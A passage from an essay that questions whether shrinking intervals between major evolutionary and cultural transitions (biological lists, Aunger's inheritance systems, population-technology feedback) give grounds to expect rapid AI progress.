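There is little evidence for a single cause. A few hard steps, rising catastrophe risk or changes in the environment could all produce the intervals in the base case. Panov cites the economist Graeme Snooks's theory that the outputs of one stage become the inputs of the next, but says it is not quantitative. Korotayev, Markov and Grinin propose in *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* that positive feedback drove both biological and social evolution. In human history, for example, a larger population produces more inventions, which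 then support a larger population. Such feedback is well suited to explaining population growth, but it may not be why eukaryotes or animals appeared when they did.

Separate lineages do not all speed up either. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) reports accelerating series of evolutionary events in primates, horses and dinosaurs, but a slowing one in echinoderms, the group that includes starfish and sea urchins. This evidence is weak because researchers chose the events in each series, but it does not support a general law of acceleration.

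Whether the cause of a past acceleration still operates depends on what that cause was. Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that the feedback between population and technology broke down when population growth slowed in the 1960s. AI might restore it, because money could then produce more researchers without anyone having to raise and educate them. This is a serious argument for faster progress, but it concerns economics and AI research, so the dates of the first cells and animals neither strengthen nor weaken it.

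Even if we accept all four premises, the biological list alone does not imply fast AI progress. If the list includes neither digital technology nor AI, the formula puts the next transition tens of millions of years away. It gives a date within centuries only if we add that technology to the list, which assumes the importance the argument was supposed to establish.

### Faster change without shorter intervals

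Defenders of the argument have a much better reply, which does not require the intervals to shrink. Aunger points out that life began with one system of inheritance, genes. Culture later added a second, and artefacts that store information a third. Each new system lets useful changes spread in ways the older ones could not. The Technium's *Major Transitions in Biology* makes a similar point about sex.

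This is right about language, which spreads useful ideas far faster than reproduction spreads useful mutations. If AI systems can copy learned skills exactly and improve their own code, they could change faster than human culture. That would be true whether the transition before language happened 150 million or 1.5 billion years ago.

But faster change after a transition doesn't necessarily bring the next one sooner. Sex probably helped eukaryotes adapt faster, yet about a billion years passed between LECA and the first animals. Language allowed people to transform their tools and societies, but none of the biological lists has an entry after language. The time to the next transition depends on how fast changes occur and how likely each one is to create a new system of inheritance. If culture produces changes 10,000 times as fast as genes do, but each is 10,000 times less likely to start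 a transition, the expected wait is the same.

Aunger thinks the extra systems of inheritance also explain why the gaps between his events shrink. His dates support this only in part. While genes were the only system, the gaps before complex cells and multicellular life were about 1.0 and 1.1 Gyr, so they did not shrink. After culture appeared, the gaps fell from 12.5 Myr to 20,000 years, although the number of systems stayed at two. Something else must have shortened them, and the choice of events may be part of the reason. An event qualifies only if the organization it created left evidence that survives today, which favors recent events.

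Aunger does not expect a singularity. By his figures, technological transitions stopped getting shorter about a century ago, and each now takes 25 to 30 years. He suggests that there is a limit to how quickly people can change the way they live and work. AI might weaken that limit by doing more of the work itself, but researchers will have to measure how fast AI improves and how quickly people adopt it to find out.
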